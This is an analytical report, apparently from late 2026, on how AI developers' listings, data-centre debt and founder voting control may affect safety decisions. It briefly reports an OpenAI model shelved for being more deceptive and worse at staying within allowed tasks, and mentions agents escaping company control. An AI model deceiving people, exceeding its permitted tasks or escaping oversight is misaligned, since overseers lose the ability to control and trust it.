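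By the end of June, there were reports that OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027, and that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13%. On 19 August, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*).

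Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview on 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

OpenAI turned to private investors instead. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October the target had fallen to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that month that sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. On 4 November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

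The round was still open in early December. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SoftBank and the venture firm Sequoia are among those expected to contribute, and that OpenAI may have to accept a lower valuation. The company now expects to list in the first half of the year.

### Was safety the reason?

The alarm about safety that Altman was responding to in September cannot have been the original reason for the delay. Reports of a delay were already circulating in June, and by August Friar was telling staff to expect a 2027 listing. The Hugging Face attack could have influenced the August timetable, since OpenAI had disclosed it four weeks earlier. Coxon's resignation may have ended the remaining chance of a 2026 listing.

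Safety problems can also delay a listing for commercial reasons. OpenAI would have had to describe in its prospectus agents that had escaped its control, just as politicians and investors were becoming more frightened of AI. Altman also wanted to work with governments and other developers on safety, and quiet-period rules would have made it riskier for him to discuss that publicly. Concern for safety and concern for the share price would both have led OpenAI to postpone.

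The $1 trillion target fits the dates in June better. It was about 17% above the March valuation, so a few more months of growth might have been enough to reach it. The target alone does not explain the September decision, because OpenAI was then asking private investors for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Price would have been a poor reason to stay private if those investors had agreed readily, but their reluctance suggests that public investors might have been reluctant too.

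OpenAI's losses gave it reasons both to list and to wait. It lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. At that rate, $20 billion would last between four and five months. The $122 billion from March would last about nine quarters, if investors paid all of it and OpenAI used cash as fast as it recorded losses. OpenAI therefore needed more money eventually, but it did not have to list in 2026. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, a difficult comparison to present to new shareholders.

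OpenAI's revenue figures may not have been ready for a prospectus either. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Annualised revenue projects a short period's sales over a year, so small changes in method can change the figure substantially. Private investors complained about the change. At a listed company, such a change could have caused the shares to fall sharply and led to a lawsuit under Rule 10b-5.

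In a December article, Kitson blames the postponement partly on Anthropic's listing, but Altman had ruled out 2026 ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Weak markets in November do help explain why the private round is struggling, and they might also affect which month of 2027 OpenAI chooses for its listing.

The timing best fits a summer decision about price and finances, which safety fears then reinforced. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Later that month, OpenAI also gave up something valuable for safety, which makes Altman's explanation more convincing.

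### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do.

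OpenAI made this decision while asking investors for $30 billion. It still faced financial pressure as a private company, since a buyer of $5 billion of shares can ask harder questions about a missed release than most public shareholders can. The shelving is therefore evidence that OpenAI will make some sacrifices for safety. But its record that summer was mixed. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some training when an earlier Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, then restarted its largest run on 28 August before updating the framework that was supposed to set the safeguards. By 10 September, GPT-6 Astra was powering a product for banks.

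A listed OpenAI would have faced a more visible penalty for shelving a model. The company forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, which is growth of almost 10% a month. If shelving one model delayed all of that growth by a month, 2027 revenue would be about $9 billion lower. Investors who valued OpenAI at the same multiple of its 2027 sales would cut a $1.25 trillion valuation by about $110 billion. This estimate is pessimistic, because older models would keep selling and a month's delay should not permanently reduce the company's value.

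A listed company would have had good legal reasons to make the same choice. OpenAI's directors would still have had to ignore the share price on a safety matter. If the company had released the model and it had caused an accident, shareholders' lawyers would have looked for the failed tests. Managers would also have found it harder to conceal the problem, since they could not safely have kept telling investors to expect an October release.

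The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and said it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A delay of that length would probably have hurt a listed company's share price for little more than a week. If OpenAI had been listed and the next model had taken a year, employees would have watched their savings shrink daily, and the Foundation's directors might have faced the kind of revolt the board faced in 2023.

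## Borrowing to build OpenAI's data centres

OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity from other companies, which borrow to build the data centres. Those companies therefore rely on OpenAI's sales to repay a large amount of debt that OpenAI itself does not owe.

### How much OpenAI plans to spend

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. A July presentation for a computing deal raised this to about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gave a lower figure of $750 billion that month.

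The February total was much lower partly because it covered fewer years. The averages below assume that the later totals all run from 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Figure | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | $175 billion |
| Told to investors, February 2026 | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| Hess, July 2026 | $750 billion | $150 billion |
| Presentation, July 2026 | $856 billion | $171 billion |

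By July, OpenAI planned to spend nearly as much each year as Altman's original figure implied. Stan cautions that the July presentation included infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition of spending.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI at face value, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus which of its contracts it cannot cancel. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would owe if it stopped using the capacity.

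OpenAI's plan depends on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or roughly 77% a year. Stan reports that even with this growth, the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over the five years. The $122 billion that investors committed in March and the $20 billion it is now seeking would cover about half of that shortfall.

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown to GPT-6.2's weak reception.

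### Who owes whom at Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data-centre campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Oracle leases the site from a developer owned by the investment firm Blue Owl. Relying on that lease, about 20 banks lent some $18 billion in 2025 (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). Blue Owl has put in about $3 billion, so lenders supplied roughly 86% of the money.

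| Link | Who owes whom | If OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contract | OpenAI owes Oracle for capacity | Oracle loses the income and needs other customers |
| Lease | Oracle owes rent to the developer's special-purpose vehicle (SPV) | Oracle still owes the rent |
| Blue Owl's stake | The SPV owes Blue Owl what remains after loan payments | Blue Owl loses money only if Oracle stops paying too |
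| Loan | The SPV owes the banks $18 billion | The banks lose money only if Oracle stops paying and the site is worth less than the debt |
| Sale of the loan | The SPV owes whoever buys a share of the loan | The buyer takes over the bank's risk |

Oracle therefore bears the first loss. A source told Reuters that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the debt costs (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). Oracle would also be left with the chips it had bought for the site. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a strongly critical newsletter, describes OpenAI as in effect renting Oracle's credit rating.

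If Oracle failed as well and the campus sold for $12 billion, Blue Owl would lose its whole $3 billion and the lenders would be $6 billion short. They could claim some unpaid rent from Oracle, but probably not much, because American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant walk away from a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth.

The banks planned to sell much of the loan to other investors. By September they were offering it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, which valued it at $16 billion to $16.4 billion, and sales had stalled. The banks had to keep more Oracle-related debt than they intended, according to a Financial Times report cited in 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Because banks limit their exposure to any one company, they can now lend less for the next Oracle site.

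In November the Dutch bank ING reportedly put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for auction, including a $25 million slice of the Jupiter debt. Ehsan (2026) points out in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that a bank might sell sound loans just to reduce its exposure to one industry.

### What happened when Jupiter ran late

Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice in September, reserving the right to delay an obligation because of events outside its control. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans that summer. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

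According to BNN Bloomberg, the notice lets Oracle pay a lower rent for longer while construction continues. Blue Owl would still receive the full rent for the agreed number of years, but the full rent would start later. It earns 9% a year on its stake during construction and expects about 11% afterwards, a difference of roughly $60 million a year on $3 billion. Peck reports that other data-centre debt tied to Oracle fell in price on the news and then partly recovered.

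A developer that chose to pause for safety could not normally invoke a force majeure clause, because the pause would be within its control. A government order to stop might qualify, depending on the contract's wording, though many contracts exclude payments from force majeure altogether. This difference gives a company with large contractual commitments a financial reason to prefer a compulsory pause to a voluntary one.

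### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia, rather than Oracle, is backing OpenAI's largest new site, in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI leases the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia agreed to back the first phase with as much as $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Lilly (2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*) reports that this phase is 4.25 gigawatts and that Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

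The first 800 megawatts should open by 2028, so Nvidia's risk lies mostly in the future. As with Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips, Nvidia might have to pay out just as its own sales fell. But Nvidia is much richer than Oracle, and lenders to the site have less reason to worry about OpenAI's sales while Nvidia's guarantee is in place.

### Oracle's debt and what investors charge for it

Oracle had $125.3 billion of debt and another $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Dubitsky puts the debt at $135 billion. The company spent $28.5 billion on capital investment in its latest reported quarter, $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in. On 3 November it priced another $20 billion of shares and bonds, Ehsan reports. Management does not expect positive free cash flow before December 2027, when the second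 half of the 2028 financial year starts.

Oracle's bonds have no collateral and few covenants, so its credit rating constrains it more than the bonds' terms do. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, one step above junk. If Oracle fell to junk, many funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell its debt.

*The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, on Oracle and CoreWeave. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost less than $60,000 a year in November 2025. On 4 December 2026 it cost nearly $385,000 a year, a record, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, those prices imply that the chance of a default within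 five years rose from about 5% to about 27%. The true chance is probably lower, since sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

Oracle pays $1.4 billion in interest a quarter, or roughly 4.5% a year on its debt. Its bonds due in 2031 now yield 8.47%. Borrowing $20 billion at that rate instead of 4.5% would cost about $800 million more a year.

Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on the day the price of insuring its debt against default hit the record, after the reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal. Dubitsky estimates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI. Credit investors are therefore already judging OpenAI, but by its sales, so a dangerous model that sold well would have made Oracle's debt look safer to them.

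### SoftBank and CoreWeave

SoftBank has borrowed mainly to buy OpenAI's shares. In March 2026 it took out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. The loan has no collateral and is due after a year. SoftBank also has a credit line secured on its shares in the chip designer Arm. If Arm's share price falls far enough, SoftBank must add collateral or repay.

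SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its investments in normal times. A lower valuation for OpenAI pushes that ratio up even if SoftBank borrows nothing more. For example, a group with $60 billion of net debt and $300 billion of investments, including a $100 billion stake in OpenAI, has a ratio of 20%. If that stake lost half its value, the ratio would rise to 24%, and the group would have little room left to fund OpenAI again.

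CoreWeave borrows against individual customer contracts. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for OpenAI, at four percentage points above the benchmark rate, or a little over 8% at the time. A subsidiary holds the equipment and the contract, which secure the loan. The subsidiary must keep a minimum amount of cash and earn enough to cover the loan payments. At the end of 2025, after a data centre ran late, the lenders agreed to relax these requirements.

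CoreWeave has almost nine dollars of debt for every dollar of shareholders' equity, and its interest bill reached $640 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan. A fall of about 10% in the value of its assets would wipe out the equity on paper. The unsecured bonds were yielding around 15% by November, up from about 9% when CoreWeave sold them in 2025.

### What a six-month halt would cost

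A hypothetical SPV spends $10 billion on a data centre. Its owners put in $1.5 billion, and it borrows the other $8.5 billion at 7%, repayable in equal yearly instalments over 15 years. It pays the lenders $933 million a year, including $595 million of interest in the first year. If the owners want an 11% annual return, or $165 million, the SPV has to charge about $1.1 billion a year in rent.

The covenants might require rent of at least 1.15 times the loan payments, in which case a fall in rent of just over 2% would let the lenders withhold cash from the owners.

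A cloud company rents the building, fills it with chips and sells all the capacity to an AI developer for $9 billion a year under a take-or-pay contract. About an eighth of that price covers the building's rent, and the rest covers chips, power, staff, the cloud company's borrowing and its profit. The developer uses half the capacity to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay it $9 billion a year. This table shows the developer's finances over six months, in billions of dollars.

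| What the developer does | Compute bill | Income | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Stops training and leaves those chips idle | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Stops training and rents out half of those chips at cost | 4.5 | 5.6 | +1.1 |
| Stops everything | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

Under take-or-pay, the developer pays the same bill in every row, so stopping training doesn't change it. Under a contract that charged only for use, the developer could have cut its bill by $2.25 billion by stopping training, or avoided the whole bill by stopping everything.

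The main cost of a training halt is the income lost later, when a new model is delayed. A six-month delay to a model that would have raised sales by half would cost the developer $2.25 billion. Renting out half the spare chips would recover half of that loss.

### Whether the debt rules out a pause

The example suggests that debt would do little to prevent a short pause in training. Chips that train models can usually serve customers as well, and the lenders do not care whether the chips are training or serving as long as the rent is paid. Existing models would stay on sale during the short wait that Dario Amodei proposed in November.

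A developer could sell only a limited amount of spare capacity. OpenAI is already missing its revenue target, so a shortage of chips may not be holding back its sales. If every developer stopped training at once, a large amount of computing power would come onto the market and its price would fall. But a general pause would also stop rivals from winning customers with newer models.

Some safety problems would also require a developer to withdraw a model that customers are already using, for example if it turned out to be helping people make weapons or escaping its controls. The result could be much closer to the last row of the table, unless older models could replace it.

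A long pause would be harder to finance, because OpenAI's plan relies on sales growing almost tenfold in four years. If that growth started a year late while the bills stayed the same, OpenAI would make $36 billion in sales for a second year and would not reach $350 billion until 2031. Its income to the end of 2030 would be $314 billion lower, which is more than the $278 billion it already expects to burn. This estimate is pessimistic, since existing models would probably keep gaining customers during a pause, but investors would be unlikely to cover even half of such a shortfall on good terms.

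OpenAI would then have to renegotiate, and its suppliers might agree. Oracle would probably rather collect late than lose the customer behind almost half of its future revenue. CoreWeave's lenders have already relaxed a covenant when a project ran behind schedule. But Oracle could offer only limited relief, because it would still owe rent on buildings it cannot give back.

The pressure is strongest before anyone declares a pause. Managers who know that the company must grow on schedule have a reason to interpret an unclear safety test favourably.

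### Lenders, shareholders and gambles

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why shareholders of an indebted company may favour gambles that its lenders dislike. Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 billion and must choose between delaying a risky model and releasing it. Delaying would leave the company worth $100 billion, while releasing the model has an even chance of success or failure.

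| Choice and result | Company is worth | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Release, and it succeeds | 170 | 80 | 90 |
| Release, and it fails | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average result of release | 90 | 45 | 45 |

Release lowers the company's value by $10 billion on average, but shareholders still expect to gain $25 billion because they keep the gains if it succeeds, while lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. If lenders anticipate this, they charge more interest or insist on covenants, so shareholders bear part of the cost.

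The incentive to gamble grows as a company gets closer to failure. If delay left this company worth only $60 billion, shareholders would get nothing, so they would have nothing to lose by gambling. Lenders would still prefer the delay, because they would receive $60 billion instead of an average of $45 billion from the gamble.

Lenders to OpenAI's data centres are badly placed to press the company for caution, even though they may have reason to want it. The banks that financed the New Mexico project lent to a special-purpose vehicle, relying on Oracle's lease. They have no contract with OpenAI that would let them object to a model, and they may never learn about its safety tests.

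OpenAI's shareholders also have limited power over its safety decisions, because its charter requires directors to ignore financial interests on such matters. To follow that rule, directors have to resist the financial incentives described in the table.

### Has any lender made safety a loan condition?

No lender appears to have announced a loan that depends on how safely an AI developer tests or releases its models. Most loan agreements are private, so some could contain such a term. The publicly known conditions at Jupiter and CoreWeave concern rent, cash and construction.

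Banks do set conditions about harm to outsiders in other kinds of lending. Many have adopted the Equator Principles, which commit them to review the environmental and social effects of large projects they finance. For a data centre, the review covers effects on water, power and local residents, but usually not the AI models run there. In 2017 ING and other banks lent the Dutch company Philips €1 billion at an interest rate that depended partly on its sustainability score, and many similar loans followed.

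A bank could copy sustainability loans and charge the developer less interest if it passed an outside safety audit. The discounts on sustainability loans are often only about 0.05 percentage points, which would be $9 million a year on $18 billion, too little to make a developer delay an important model. A harsher term, such as a right to demand repayment after a serious incident, would get managers' attention, but it could also encourage them to hide incidents. The lender might not want to use it, since demanding repayment could bankrupt the borrower.

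Companies between OpenAI and the banks, such as Oracle and Nvidia, have more practical leverage because they could require safety audits in return for computing capacity or a guarantee. But both earn more when OpenAI grows, and Oracle badly needs that growth.

### The dispute over a government guarantee

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps government would help finance its chips. She spoke of a government "backstop", or guarantee, which would lower the interest rate and allow more borrowing against the same equity. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

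The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he considered a separate matter.

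In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, OpenAI had already proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit lowers the cost of building but does not make the government repay lenders if OpenAI fails, so the request did not strictly contradict Altman's statement.

A government guarantee would save borrowers a lot of money. If it lowered the rate on the example SPV's loan from 7% to 5%, the yearly payment would fall from $933 million to $819 million. But taxpayers would take on the risk of default, and lenders would have less reason to check whether the data centre was a sound investment. Nvidia's backing for Ohio works similarly, except that its shareholders carry the risk instead of taxpayers.

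### Would governments hesitate to order a slowdown?

AI debt could give the industry some political protection even without a formal guarantee. JPMorgan expects investment-grade bonds and loans to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years, and riskier borrowing to provide about $350 billion more. Insurers and pension funds are among the usual buyers of such debt, so a government that ordered a long slowdown might hurt savers who never chose to invest in AI, as well as banks and construction workers.

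Sacks's answer to the bailout question was that competitors can replace one failed developer, but a government order that applied to every developer would reduce the income behind all of their debt at once. Officials would also have seen how nervous investors already are. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on the day the ING auction became public, although no government had ordered anything.

Governments have accepted large financial losses when they judged a danger serious enough. In 2020, many closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, then supported the affected businesses with loans and grants. A government could support AI lenders in a similar way, or it could restrict training but let companies keep selling existing models.

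If lenders expected the government to compensate them for a slowdown, they would lend more cheaply to AI projects now, and a later order to slow down would become even more expensive. Most of Oracle's $288 billion of future leases are for capacity that is not yet in use, so a limit announced before the developers borrow for those sites would leave far fewer lenders to compensate.

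## How Meta and Alphabet borrow, and who can vote against them

Google, now part of Alphabet, listed its shares in 2004, and Facebook, now Meta, did so in 2012. For most of the time since, advertising revenue paid for everything they built. Both companies now also borrow to pay for AI, and Alphabet has started selling new shares. Their founders can still outvote all other shareholders combined.

### Who owns the Hyperion data centre

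Meta is building Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the campus into a joint venture with Blue Owl, the investment firm that also owns OpenAI's site in New Mexico. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The buildings, power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion, excluding chips.

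A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called Beignet Investor raised the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). The bonds pay about 6.6% interest and run until 2049, AI CERTs reports. The investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta will rent the whole campus. *Study*, by the blogger findvalue23, describes five lease periods of four years each, starting in June 2029. Meta must pay rent from that date even if construction is late, though it later receives credits. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget, so it would pay at least half of a 10% overrun, or about $1.35 billion.

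Meta can end its lease at the end of any four-year period. Bisnow notes that leases for data centres this large usually last at least ten years. Investors would be unlikely to lend until 2049 based on a four-year lease alone, so Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

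### What Meta would owe if it left early

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must pay the joint venture in cash, up to a cap.

The example below assumes that the SPV repays its bonds in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, that Meta guarantees a value equal to the unpaid debt, and that the payment stays below the cap. Each instalment is then about $2.5 billion, and the rent must be at least that much. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

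| Meta leaves after | Rent already paid | Debt left | Meta owes if the campus is worth $20 billion | Meta owes if it is worth $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10.0 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| 8 years | 20.0 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| 12 years | 30.0 | 15.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 16 years | 40.0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The guarantee would cost Meta more if every developer slowed down at once than if only Meta did. If only Meta slowed down, another developer might want the campus, which would support its value. In a general slowdown, few would want it, and leaving after four years could cost Meta $16.2 billion, or about six and a half years' rent.

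Meta could afford either, since even $16.2 billion is less than half its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle, which cannot terminate its lease in New Mexico, has much less freedom.

### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

Under American accounting rules, a company must count an SPV's debt as its own if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's results and stands to absorb a significant part of the gains or losses. The guarantee exposes Meta to large losses, so whether it must count the debt depends mainly on whether it has that power. Meta manages the construction and will run the site, but it concluded that it does not control the decisions that matter most.

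Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but named it a critical audit matter, the label auditors use for especially difficult judgements. Bond buyers lent at 6.6% because they expected Meta to pay, and IFR argues that the accounting treatment fits badly with that view of the risk.

The lease adds little to Meta's reported debts for now. A tenant records a lease when the lease begins, and counts only the periods it is reasonably certain to use. In the example, the rent before discounting would be about $10 billion for one four-year period and $50 billion for all five. Meta would record as a liability only the part of the guarantee it expected to pay.

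The rating agency S&P considered the bonds almost as safe as Meta's own debt, despite the separation. It rated them A+, one step below Meta's rating at the time. But Meta's own 20-year bonds, sold the same month, paid about one percentage point less. On $27.3 billion, the difference is roughly $300 million a year, which is part of what Meta pays for the right to leave and for showing less debt on its balance sheet.

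### Bonds, new shares and negative cash flow

Meta also sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds in October 2025. Alphabet raised over $85 billion of debt in six currencies in the year to June 2026, which took its total above $100 billion, according to Alphabet (2026). That debt included a 100-year sterling bond. Alphabet borrowed another $28.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026).

Alphabet also sold shares in June. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) describes a package that included $10 billion of stock for the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet raised about $50 billion immediately and can sell the other $40 billion of stock gradually, but it planned to use about $30 billion of that second amount for taxes on employees' shares rather than for data centres.

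The two companies' cash flow shows why they needed outside money. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, third quarter 2025 | 10.6 | 24.5 |
| Free cash flow, second quarter 2026 | 0.8 | −5.9 |
| Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 | −2.1 | −9.1 |
| Capital spending, third quarter 2026 | 34.9 | 51.4 |

Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026).

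Neither company depends on investors as OpenAI does. Meta could have broken even in the third quarter by cutting capital spending by 6%, and Alphabet by cutting it by 18%, so both would still have a profitable business if they decided to train fewer models. But they have less room to cut spending as they sign contracts for later years. Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its October filing, some of them running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

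### Do investors punish spending too little?

These companies' shares have often fallen because investors thought the companies were spending too much. The table shows how the shares moved on the first trading day after each announcement.

| Date | What the company announced | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Meta forecast higher spending while revenue was falling | −25% |
| February 2023 | Meta cut its spending plans and promised to buy back more shares | +23% |
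| October 2025 | Meta raised its spending plans | −11% |
| January 2026 | Meta forecast up to $135 billion of capital spending, with strong sales | +10% |
| October 2026 | Alphabet reported a second quarter of negative cash flow and slower growth in search | −12.6% |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). At that day's closing price of $283.82, the voting shares Alphabet sold in its June offering were worth a fifth less than buyers had paid. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes analysts who disagreed about the cause of the fall. One blamed slow growth in search, and another said investors were punishing Alphabet for funding AI with shareholders' money.

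Lenders have been calmer than shareholders. On the day in October 2025 when Meta's shares fell 11%, investors placed orders for about $125 billion of its bonds, four times what it sold. S&P rated those bonds AA−, its fourth-highest grade. Meta looked very likely to repay them because of its advertising income.

Meta's 2023 rally is the best evidence that investors reward restraint, but Meta was cutting costs rather than holding back anything dangerous, and its main business did not suffer. A developer that delayed a valuable model for safety would save money but also lose sales, so investors might respond differently.

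There are clearer signs that investors punish a company for falling behind. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement, and investors worried that Microsoft was ahead. A year later, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people because some were historically inaccurate, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the next Monday. In both cases investors were reacting to a faulty product, so they had some reason to want more careful testing. Neither case shows that they objected to low spending or to a safety delay itself.

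Harm to the public sometimes has little effect on a company's share price. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' safety cost Meta $10 billion in the third quarter. A few hours before the results came out, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion over an old privacy scandal. The shares still rose more than 5% in after-hours trading because revenue was growing faster than expected.

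### How the founders keep their votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) puts Larry Page and Sergey Brin's combined share of the vote at 52.7%. They own less than 11% of the company, according to the shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

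Mark Zuckerberg can win a shareholder vote at Meta without anyone else's support. He has 60.6% of the votes with 13.4% of the shares, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Share buybacks helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013, because Meta mostly bought shares held by the public. By October 2026, Meta had gone four quarters without buying back shares because it needed the cash for AI.

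Meta's management told the board in May 2026 that the company might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, starting as early as that autumn. Zuckerberg then told a committee of independent directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). The committee met 33 times over eight months, and its members discussed resigning at one point.

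They settled on a new non-voting Class C share. After a new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027, every shareholder will receive one for each share they own. Meta can then sell more Class C shares without reducing Zuckerberg's vote. He can sell a fifth of his own Class C shares freely, which would cut his stake from 13.4% to about 12.1% but leave his votes unchanged. To sell the rest, he must sell or convert an equal number of voting shares.

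Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary voting shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. The new share class therefore does more to preserve the size of his majority than to keep him from losing it. It also gives him more reason to want a high share price, because later distributions of Class C shares depend on "extraordinary stock price targets", according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026).

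Other shareholders did not get to vote on the plan, because companies that hold Zuckerberg's shares had 56.1% of the votes and approved it in writing without a meeting. Some shareholders have sued to stop it, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). An earlier lawsuit led Facebook to drop a similar plan in 2017, just before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify.

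The committee's reasons for acting quickly show that AI developers are also competing for funding. It wanted Meta to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta acknowledged that it had enough capital for its current needs. If each developer raises money early because it fears the others will use up the supply, all of them will have more to spend on AI than they had planned.

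### Shareholder proposals on AI

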